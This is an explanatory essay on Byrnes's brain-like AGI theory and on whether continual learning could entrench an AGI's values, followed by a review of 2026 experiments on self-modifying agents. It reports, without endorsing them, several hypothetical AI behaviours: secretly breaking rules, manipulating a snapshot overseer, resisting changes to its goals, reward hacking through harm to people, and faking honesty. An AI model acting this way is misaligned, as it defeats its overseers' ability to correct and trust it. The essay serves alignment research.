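An artificial general intelligence (AGI) that never stopped learning could be in much the same position as Maya. Its wants would affect what it did, and what it did would affect what it wanted next. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has thought about such a machine in detail. He calls it "brain-like AGI", meaning a hypothetical AGI that learns the way he thinks the human brain does.

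### A learning part and a steering part

In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. The learning part, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes mostly ready-made from the genes and issues rewards. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's steering part rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards gaining status, so the two animals end up wanting different things even though their learning machinery is similar.

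Programmers would write an AGI's steering part, including the reward function, which scores what happens to the agent. The agent's learned values are what it has come to want through experience. People dislike pain without being taught, for example, but have to learn to want to get out of debt. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes argues that all human desires, even for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the reward function. He points out that if the game-playing program MuZero got a reward of zero whatever it did, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice.

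Byrnes describes learned values as forming one thought at a time. When a thought comes up, such as going to a café, the learning part estimates how good it is. The steering part accepts or overrules that estimate, using its own information such as pain and taste. A thought that scores well stays and guides action; otherwise another thought replaces it. After the steering part overrules an estimate, the learning part adjusts its later ones. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes this from learning facts. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone a new belief, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire.

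The neuroscience is unsettled. A sympathetic article in the magazine Asterisk calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details", though it cites some supporting evidence, such as a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the regions he assigns to steering. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. But even if he is wrong about the brain, an AGI could have a reward function, learned values and continual learning, which are enough to raise the question of a loop.

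### An agent that never stops learning

Developers of large language models usually train a model before releasing it. Later conversations affect the model's temporary activity but don't change its weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning after release, as people do unless they have severe amnesia. He imagines an AGI that has learned that demand curves usually slope down and then reads that many studies find no effect of minimum wages on unemployment. It would work out a subtler view and keep it, using the same process whether it was still in the laboratory or had been at work for two years.

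Byrnes thinks continual learning, or something with similar effects, is essential for a capable AGI but makes it harder to keep safe. In an argument he last revised in March 2026, he compares the AGI to a new president who sincerely wants to serve the country and avoid corruption. The president can give an honest accountant the passwords to every bank account and ask her to report anything suspicious. Regular meetings with a trustworthy friend might help too. But nothing the president does now can reliably settle what the president will want later. Similarly, an AGI might be trying in good faith to help people today, but nobody could be sure that it would still be trying after six months of reading, thinking and having new ideas.

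This argument gives a reason for doubt without giving a reason to expect the worst. Some presidents stay honest, and the AGI might too.

As one remedy, Byrnes considers keeping a snapshot of the AGI as it is now, starting it up from time to time and letting it veto some of what the later version does. He thinks this is reasonable and may even be a good idea, but he objects that the later version might trick or manipulate the snapshot, or might have changed for the better, in which case the snapshot would hold it back.

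The snapshot would also fall behind. After a year of inventing new concepts, the later version might make proposals that the snapshot couldn't follow. The snapshot could study them, but it also learns continually, so studying might change what it wants. Programmers could limit this by restoring it from a backup after each use, but it would then have to catch up every time. A veto over actions also wouldn't stop the values behind them from changing, so to interrupt a loop like Maya's, the snapshot would have to veto experiences, for example by refusing to let the later version spend another month on its favourite kind of work.

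### An argument in four premises

Byrnes is worried about change in any direction. Research on niche-picking suggests a more specific worry, which is that an AGI's early values might grow stronger because it acts on them. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The agent's current values affect which experiences it has.
2. Those experiences change its values.
3. The changes mostly strengthen the values that led to the experiences.
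4. Whatever pulls its values back is too weak to stop this.

The argument is an inference from human development. Byrnes doesn't make it in this form, although much of his writing bears on it.

**Values affect experiences.** This is the easiest premise to accept, since an agent that acts on its wants will usually do what it wants. It may also avoid some experiences on purpose. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to get addicted, and he calls this sort of choice "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AGI that understood how it learned could likewise avoid situations that would change its desires.

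However, an AGI might have little choice about how it spends its time, for example if a company assigned all its tasks. Programmers might also make it curious, which would push it towards things it doesn't yet value. Byrnes thinks an AGI will need a curiosity drive early in training, because otherwise it would never learn enough to become capable. But he thinks programmers could probably switch the drive off later. The AGI would then look for new information only when it expected this to help with its goals.

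Experiences change values, and in a brain-like AGI they would do so by design, but the AGI might try to prevent this. Agents with very different goals have reason to take some of the same steps, such as stopping their goals from changing, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Byrnes imagines a man who is desperate to prevent nuclear war and is halfway through a long disarmament project. He would refuse a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he wants the project to succeed. An AGI could go further and edit its own learning process. Programmers could also pause its learning of desires while letting it go on learning facts.

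Byrnes considers resistance to change a strong default but not a certainty, since people often welcome how their desires change with age. If an AGI did freeze its values, they would last without help from its surroundings. Freezing them would rule out amplification, but it would preserve bad values as well as good ones.

**The changes strengthen the same values.** This premise applies the corresponsive principle to a machine. It is the weakest of the four, because correspondence has less support in people than selection or socialization. Byrnes describes some ways it could happen. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines a man called Bob who loves the taste of wine. Bob finds other people's enthusiasm for wine exciting, so he comes to admire wine enthusiasts. He wants the approval of people he admires, and eventually he takes pride in being a connoisseur,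 so that a simple liking has become part of how he sees himself. Byrnes admits he is still hazy about some of the details.

A less pleasant example is an AGI in training that sometimes breaks small rules to get what it wants. Its programmers punish only the violations they catch. The others succeed, so the AGI learns that breaking rules in secret is generally a good idea and tries it on a larger scale. Its tendency to break rules leads to experiences that strengthen that tendency, as the corresponsive principle predicts.

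But the reward is what strengthens the tendency. If the programmers had caught every violation, the same tendency would have led to experiences that weakened it. Byrnes expects learning to bring an agent's values closer and closer to its reward function, whatever values it started with. If a favourite activity is less rewarding than the agent expected, the agent should come to value it less. Correspondence therefore requires either a reward function that happens to favour the agent's existing values or something extra, such as Bob's pride.

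The fourth premise depends on how well the agent corrects its mistakes, and a small example makes this easier to see.

### Two activities

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between activities A and B. It values A at 1.0, which is the reward A gives. It values B at 0.8, but B would give a reward of 1.5. The agent always chooses the activity it values more, then moves that activity's value a quarter of the way towards the reward it received. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is a simple version of the one Byrnes describes.

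The agent chooses A and receives the 1.0 it expected, so it has nothing to correct. It keeps choosing A, and its value for B stays at 0.8. Trying B would change its mind, but it never tries B because it values A more, so it misses out on 0.5 every time. This is maintenance, because the gap between the two values stays at 0.2. Maya would be in the same position if she enjoyed selling phones and never tried working in an archive, which she would have enjoyed even more.

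Now suppose that practice also adds 0.1 to A's value each time. If the agent goes on correcting A as before, the rule is:

new value of A = old value + 0.1 + ¼ × (1.0 − old value)

The table shows the gap between the agent's values for A and B, with and without that correction.

| | Gap at the start | After 10 choices | After 20 choices | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice effect | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
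| Practice effect, A corrected | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Practice effect, A never corrected | 0.20 | 1.20 | 2.20 | Grows without limit |

Both practice effects cause amplification, but correction soon stops it. A's value levels off at 1.4, where the 0.1 that practice adds equals the 0.1 that correction takes away. In the simple model of the loop, whether Maya's extraversion would level off depended on the same balance between strengthening and pulling back.

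An agent might not correct its value for A for two reasons. It might be getting better at A, so that the reward from A really does rise by 0.1 each time. In that case, A is as rewarding as B after five rounds of practice, and the agent is then right to stick with A, unless practice would have improved B too. Or the agent might be growing attached to A for no good reason and never checking. Its values would look the same in both cases, so its programmers would have to measure the actual reward from A to tell which is happening.

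Trying B occasionally could break the loop, especially early on. If the agent still values A at 1.0, two tries are enough, because they raise B's value from 0.80 to 0.98 and then to 1.11. If A's value has levelled off at 1.4, it takes seven tries. If nothing has corrected A's value for ten rounds, it reaches 2.0, and no number of tries will help, because B's reward never exceeds 1.5.

Sometimes even trying B doesn't help. Byrnes gives the example of people who fear harmless garden spiders. The thought of a spider alarms them, and their brains treat the alarm as evidence of danger. They may see thousands of spiders without becoming less afraid, and may need carefully designed exposure therapy.

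If B is a better way of helping people, avoiding it is a loss. But the reward function might give 1.5 for something the programmers never intended. If it rewards good ratings from people, for example, the agent could get a high reward by kidnapping the raters' families, and the programmers would much prefer that it never discovered this. Byrnes says that deliberate incomplete exploration can therefore be good or bad from the programmers' point of view, since it can keep good values from being corrupted but can also keep bad ones from being corrected.

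### The pull of the reward function

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that early values persist. One view is that children learn patterns of thought and behaviour and then get stuck with them for life. Another, which Byrnes thinks is mostly right, is that people go on learning and gradually settle into whatever suits their innate reward function. People move house, change jobs, fall in love and talk to many others. Byrnes calls this "shaking the jar" because it makes people try patterns they would otherwise have missed, including ones they found unappealing as children.

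If this is also true of an AGI, its starting values matter much less than its reward function. Something would eventually make it try B, and it would find that B gives more reward.

Byrnes argues from evidence that the effects of parenting style tend to fade when children grow up, and that whole societies change their minds. For example, most Americans once opposed gay marriage, and nobody had a mobile phone. These facts count against the idea that people usually get stuck. They are weaker evidence that innate rewards decide where people settle, because niche-picking could also make parental influence fade.

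Byrnes also accepts that people sometimes get stuck, as with childhood phobias and regional accents. A reader of his essay objected that people can in principle move to any pattern that rewards them, but getting there might take more than a lifetime.

Even in Byrnes's account, the habits people settle into depend on where they spend their time. He says that children learn one set of habits that feels rewarding around their parents and another around their friends. The reward function determines how rewarding an experience would be, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will try it. An agent that chooses its company therefore has some influence over what it learns from its reward function.

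Programmers would have more control over an AGI than parents have over a child. Byrnes points out that a parent might praise a child a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, while a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might get an inner reward for them 3,000 times a day. Parents can't change what their child finds rewarding, but programmers can write the AGI's reward function. If they make a mistake in it, though, a strong pull towards the reward function is a problem, because wide exploration will help the AGI find the mistake.

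The AGI's reward function might also change. People already use drugs such as Ozempic to feel less hungry, and an AGI with access to its own code could alter its drives much more easily.

### How an AGI would differ from a person

An AGI might go through the loop much faster than a person. Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Speed alone wouldn't make amplification more likely, because the agent would also correct itself faster. In the two-activity example, an agent that chose 100 times as often would reach the same gap of 0.60, only sooner. Speed matters more when the correction comes from people. An AGI that thought 100 times as fast as its supervisors would do more than eight years' worth of thinking between monthly checks.

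Experience that depends on the outside world would be slower to gain. An AGI can't run a year-long medical trial in four days, so activities it can do entirely by thinking might come to dominate its experience.

Programmers could also copy an AGI. Byrnes compares this to spending decades raising and educating one person and then instantly making 1,000 duplicates, who could start 1,000 different jobs with only a little extra training. If the original undervalued B, all the duplicates would too. Human groups usually contain someone with different tastes, like Ines, who could tell Maya what working in an archive is like. But copies also make experiments easier, because programmers could have one copy try B for a while, compare it with the rest and delete it if they disliked the result.

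An AGI might have far more options than a person. Maya can choose between jobs that already exist, but a sufficiently capable AGI could invent new activities and technologies. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes connects this with AI safety researcher Nate Soares's "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour doesn't. Byrnes focuses on AIs that can come up with ideas, keep the ones that make sense and build on them indefinitely. Each discovery gives such an AI new options, so it keeps putting itself in situations that nothing in its past has prepared it for.

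Byrnes illustrates this with Ev, an imaginary designer who created humans 100,000 years ago. Ev gave them a taste for sweet food and an urge to explore, which suited life in Africa at the time. Ev returns today to find them eating ice cream and exploring imaginary worlds in video games. Their innate drives are the same, but they have built surroundings that satisfy those drives much more directly, in ways Ev would have struggled to foresee.

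The ice cream story supports the claim that values affect experiences, since people made ice cream because they liked sweet things. It provides little support for the corresponsive principle. Ice cream has changed what people eat, but we have no reason from the story to think that eating it makes them like sweetness more.

Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) argues that human abilities advanced rapidly for reasons specific to evolution, which makes evolution a bad analogy for training an AI. Byrnes partly agrees, which is why Ev designs people directly instead of letting them evolve. Beren Millidge is more optimistic about values. He argues that it is generally easier to know what one wants than how to achieve it, so an AI could learn human preferences about things that nobody can do yet. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague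 but is firmly against making one. He accepts that a robust motivation to be helpful could guide an AI through many new situations, but doubts whether it would survive repeated changes in how the AI understands the world.

The fourth difference is that people press one another into responsible adult roles. An AGI could be under even more pressure if a company chose its tasks and watched everything it did. But a very powerful AGI might be able to ignore people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes presents a debate about whether such an AGI would keep behaving well. The pessimist says that people stay honest partly because they might get caught, and that they tend to go wrong when they have unchecked power or no social contact. The optimist replies that some people are honest because they take pride in it, and that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble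 during 30 years in power in Singapore. Byrnes concludes that good motives can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if they are the right kind.

### Whether good values could deepen too

The loop could strengthen an AGI's good values. Suppose an AGI likes telling the truth and chooses work in which honesty matters. People come to trust it, it enjoys their trust, and it becomes more committed to honesty. It might also deliberately protect that commitment by avoiding situations that would tempt it to lie.

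Byrnes's favourite plan for AGI relies on something similar. He would give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion, a delight in understanding, and some human-like social drives. He hopes it would then come to take pride in working out the truth and sharing it, as Bob came to take pride in knowing about wine. Byrnes thinks this is how he came to care so much about honesty. He says that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems even worse.

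The hopeful version depends heavily on what the AGI learns first. Byrnes suspects that an AGI that wants approval would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. A loop that started at that stage would strengthen the habit of seeming honest. Byrnes also considers it wishful thinking to hope, as some researchers do, that an AGI roughly willing to accept correction would become more willing by itself.

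An AGI might also become more and more committed to a value while the meaning of that value shifted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers an AGI that wants "human flourishing". As it learned more and met stranger situations, its idea of flourishing could change until it no longer matched what people mean by the word. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith might promote flourishing in some ways and not in others. An AGI without human-like social drives would lack the moral feelings that people can consult in such hard cases.

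Programmers could try to prevent drift by locking in certain values, such as opposition to torture. Byrnes sees a dilemma, because locking values in rules out moral progress and may produce something that fails when the world changes, but if programmers lock in nothing, nobody can predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding.

If he had to choose, Byrnes would mostly leave values free to develop and hope that the AGI uses its foresight to protect the ones that matter to it. He points out that people already do this with the next generation, whose choices nobody can predict. But each generation of people is born with much the same innate drives as the last, whereas an AGI would start with whatever drives its programmers wrote.

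## Experiments with AI agents that shape their own learning

Agents based on language models can already choose tasks, keep notes, rewrite their own instructions and train on their own work, although nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Several experiments from 2026 test parts of the loop in these agents. The experiments differ in what carries over from one task to the next: the model's weights, a memory file, a written statement of values or only the work itself.

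### Selection and socialization in separate models

A language model's choice of task depends on the character it is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered models two tasks and recorded which one they completed. When the models were prompted to play an evil character instead of their default helpful assistant, their preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, so the assistant's preferences barely predicted the evil character's. This is a selection effect, but the models did not learn from the tasks they chose.

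Other work shows something like a socialization effect. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) trained language models further on text from different fields and found that their scores on a Big Five questionnaire changed. The researchers, not the models, chose the text. The scores also depended on the wording of the text, with more commands leading to higher extraversion, so the models may have learned little more than a writing style.

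### Coding agents with assigned values

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) studied Claude Opus 5 agents that improved a computer program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. In each session, an agent read its instructions, changed the program, tested it and saved the result. It remembered nothing from earlier sessions but inherited the saved code and notes.

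The instructions included a value statement of about 135 words. Liang and colleagues wrote four of these, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values:

- Openness to change (which isn't the Big Five trait) meant preferring bold changes and keeping several approaches going at once.
- Conservation meant taking small, well-tested steps and treating a solved problem as finished.
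- Self-enhancement meant beating records that others had set.
- Self-transcendence meant writing code that people could follow and using no more than a fair share of the computer.

There were also two control groups. One read only that it had no inherent values. The other read a placebo of similar length about evening light, birdsong and the smell of rain.

Each group made ten attempts at each of six tasks. One task, a programming-contest problem, was to write a program that draws a net around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. The agents chose how to change their programs but not which task to work on. The software restored the original value statement before every session, so the values couldn't change.

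The values affected the scores. With all six tasks on a common scale, a randomly chosen run with openness values beat a randomly chosen run without values about 69% of the time, while a run with conservation values did so about 37% of the time. On the fishing problem, all ten openness runs beat all ten conservation runs. The placebo made little difference overall, although it lowered scores on the game 2048.

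This is less surprising than it sounds, because the statements contain a lot of practical advice. An agent that treats a solved problem as finished will probably do badly on a task that rewards further improvement. These values are also written instructions, unlike the learned values of a brain-like AGI.

The programs also differed. On the fishing problem, every conservation agent kept to a method that adjusts the net column by column, and every openness agent moved to a more flexible one. For each program, Liang and colleagues also identified the five most similar programs. By chance, about 15% of these would come from agents with the same values. The share rose from 20% after the first session to 33% after the last. But when they controlled for program length, the share was 20% at both points, so the rise seems to have come mainly from some agents writing longer programs than others.

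Each session began with code that earlier choices had shaped, so the agents' surroundings could become more different while their values stayed fixed. This resembles the altering step of niche-picking. The size of the divergence depended on how much the agents could alter. In the game 2048, the gap between the best and worst groups was 1.81 standard deviations when agents could rewrite the whole program, but 0.70 when they could only adjust the settings of a fixed program.

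### When agents could rewrite their values

Liang and colleagues repeated the fishing problem with agents that could edit their value statements in every session and pass the edits on. The table shows the average final scores.

| Starting values | Fixed | Self-revised |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
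| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Range | 60,383 | 20,391 |

The range was three times as wide with fixed values as with self-revised ones. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant, and the rise was barely so (p = 0.045). The order of the groups stayed the same except that self-transcendence and the group without values swapped places.

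This is a range of task scores, so it doesn't show that the agents' values converged. Agents with quite different values could write equally good fishing programs, just as Maya and Ines could earn the same salary in a phone shop and an archive without becoming any more alike.

In a preliminary reading of the revised statements, Liang and colleagues found that most had become highly specific to the task and tended to grow to several times their original length. The agents may have given up their original values, or they may have kept them but added a lot of similar advice about drawing nets. Either could make the scores converge. To tell which happened, researchers would have to compare the statements or give the agents choices unrelated to the task.

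The agents could see how well their programs did on practice cases, which might have led the conservation agents to drop unhelpful values. But the openness agents revised the most successful values and did worse, so the agents weren't simply correcting their mistakes. Whatever the explanation, the experiment provides no evidence of amplification.

### Stated values that persist

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) measured what agents wrote about their values. Six models each started with an empty system prompt, which holds the instructions a model reads before a conversation. They could write a prompt, test it in conversations, revise it and decide when to stop. In some runs they had no goal, and in others their goal was to make themselves happier or better.

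Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through revision, even in a run that Stroganov extended to 101 rounds. Whether a model stopped revising depended more on the model than on its goal. The two Claude models stopped in every run, while GPT-4o stopped in 11% of its runs.

This looks like maintenance, but the prompts may have had little to do with it. The models' weights never changed, so the same model wrote every revision. The weights could act as a set point that pulls the stated values back whatever the previous prompt contained. Having one model take over a prompt that another had written would test this. Stroganov also measured what the prompts stated, not how the models behaved, and a model can keep writing "honesty" in its prompt while becoming less honest.

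### Drift without an attacker

Agents can also pick up bad habits from ordinary work, because a shortcut that helps with one task can do harm in another. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave personal-assistant agents a series of harmless tasks and let them update their instructions, memory or tools. They then tested the agents on new tasks, alongside copies that had never updated anything. One agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

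Across all the versions of the tasks that Das and colleagues tried, the updated agents behaved unsafely in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their copies without the updates in 833 (24%). The comparison strengthens the case that updating caused some failures. It doesn't show how common such failures are, because Das and colleagues used an automated search for tasks on which the updated agent would fail and its copy wouldn't. They also assigned all the tasks, so the agents chose what to record but not what to experience. The tests measured safety and task completion, and unsafe behavior such as leaking an address doesn't show that an agent's values have changed.

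*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 683 papers and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how often agents drift without an attacker. Many experiments plant harmful material in an agent's memory or training tasks, which shows only that drift is possible. Chen and colleagues recommend giving agents a stream of tasks that nobody has tampered with, repeating the same safety tests throughout, and recording which updates the agents kept and which they rejected.

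PASB tests sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what users say, and lets agents decide what to save to memory. Across twelve models, agents later failed in 72% of cases where they had saved something and 45% of cases where they hadn't. Saving may have caused some of the failures, but an agent that was easily convinced might also have been more likely both to save a user's claim and to repeat it later. Many studies of people have the same weakness.

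### The assumptions behind a trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that drift is unavoidable in some conditions. Their "trilemma" is that a society of AI agents can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety. They define safety as how closely the agents' outputs match an ideal set by human values. The argument needs several assumptions:

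- After the start, no information about the ideal reaches the agents.
- In each round, the agents train only on a limited sample of their own outputs.
- Some safe behaviour is so rare that the sample often misses it.
- Behaviour tends to become rarer when neither it nor anything similar is in the sample.

Suppose an agent refuses a certain dangerous request in one of every 1,000 outputs. A sample of 1,000 outputs will contain none of these refusals 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Training the agent on such a sample makes the refusals rarer, so the next sample is more likely to miss them too. Common behaviour fills the training data, so repeatedly training agents on their own outputs could strengthen what they already do, even if nothing rewards it.

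The mathematics of isolation shows only that the agents can't gain information about the ideal. The amount they have could stay the same, so the predicted decline depends on the last two assumptions. Chen and colleagues treat the trilemma as a design constraint, not a universal law. It wouldn't apply, for example, to agents that regularly receive reliable corrections from people.

Wang and colleagues also ran two isolated systems based on the model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. One updated the model's weights using questions the agents generated themselves, and the other stored summaries of the agents' conversations in memory. In the first system, the harmfulness of responses to deliberate attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Both systems also became less truthful. These are measures of behaviour, which is closer to values than task skill is. But the experiment had no similar system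 that received outside correction, so it can't show how much isolation contributed.

### Keeping what works

An environment can also determine which behaviour an agent learns from. In *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026), a small language model wrote code to free up storage space in a simulated computer network. The researchers kept each attempt that gained space, in full, as training data for the next version of the model and discarded the others. The model chose its own strategies, training updated its weights, and the main results measured its skill.

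One line of models was trained on data from all previous rounds. In separate tests, it gained 5.2 gigabytes of storage space per run before training, 18.1 after one round and 25.6 after twelve. Another line was trained on only the last three rounds, so an older strategy could survive only if newer models kept using it. Dodgson and colleagues report that models regularly reuse the most useful strategies. This reuse maintains a skill, and it depends on the strategy continuing to work. Since the prompt always stated the goal, the experiment can't show whether the models came to value storage space for its own sake.

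Choosing an experience doesn't guarantee learning from it. In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied systems that generate their own practice problems, pick those that seem neither too easy nor too hard, and keep whatever model the training produces. In 60 of 96 updates on problems with valid answers, training didn't make correct answers more likely. Many problems had also seemed suitable only by chance. When the models in two systems answered again, 42 to 52% of the chosen problems were no longer at the right level.

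Yang and colleagues therefore separated the choice of problems from the choice of model. They tested each newly trained model on fresh questions and kept it only if it beat the current one. In three systems, this cut the share of accepted updates that were harmful from 47–77% to 13–16%. They measured mathematics and reasoning, but programmers could use a similar check for values. The agent could still choose any experience, and the check would interrupt the loop after that experience had changed the agent.

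### A test of correspondence

None of these experiments tests correspondence. That would require measuring an agent's values, letting it choose its experiences and learn from them, and then measuring the same values again.

| Experiment | What the agent chose | What carried over | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, fixed values | Changes to a program | Code and notes | Task scores and code |
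| Liang and colleagues, self-revised values | Changes to a program and to its values | Code, notes and written values | Task scores |
| Stroganov | Its instructions and when to stop | Written instructions | Stated values |
| Das and colleagues | What to record | Instructions, memory or tools | Safety and task completion |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions or messages | Weights or memory | Safety and truthfulness |
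| Dodgson and colleagues | Strategies | Weights | Task skill |
| Yang and colleagues | Practice problems | Weights | Task skill |

A proper test could work like this:

1. Train copies of one model to have different values, for example making half of them bold and half cautious.
2. Measure boldness and several other values, such as honesty, through choices unrelated to the tasks that follow.
3. Let some copies choose their tasks, give others tasks at random, and give the rest tasks that copies with the opposite values chose.
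4. Let all the copies learn from their tasks in the same way.
5. Repeat the measurements.

Suppose the bold and cautious copies start one standard deviation apart in boldness. The invented results below show how to interpret the final gap.

| Gap after chosen tasks | Gap after random tasks | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.7 | Amplification |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Maintenance |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Choosing tasks makes no difference |
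| 0.5 | 0.7 | Chosen tasks weaken the values that led to them |

The result would count as correspondence only if boldness also changed more than the other values. The copies with swapped tasks would show what happens to an agent that, like Ines, does work that suits someone else. Random assignment would remove the late selection that complicates studies of people's jobs. Researchers would also have to vary which tasks earn the most reward, so that the reward function doesn't always favour boldness.

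Researchers need to measure an agent's values before its first task. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tracked the values of simulated people in conversation. It compared their overall position with their first two conversations and found that only 1.9 to 6.4% of them drifted, depending on the model. Yet many who were meant to have moderate values ended up with more traditional ones. A study that starts measuring late could miss such a shift. Researchers should also measure values in a fresh conversation, since Chen and colleagues warn that a long conversation can affect behaviour without any lasting update.

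The test would need about 1,600 copies in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them. Ten runs per group were enough to distinguish openness from conservation on the fishing problem, but effects in studies of people are usually much smaller.
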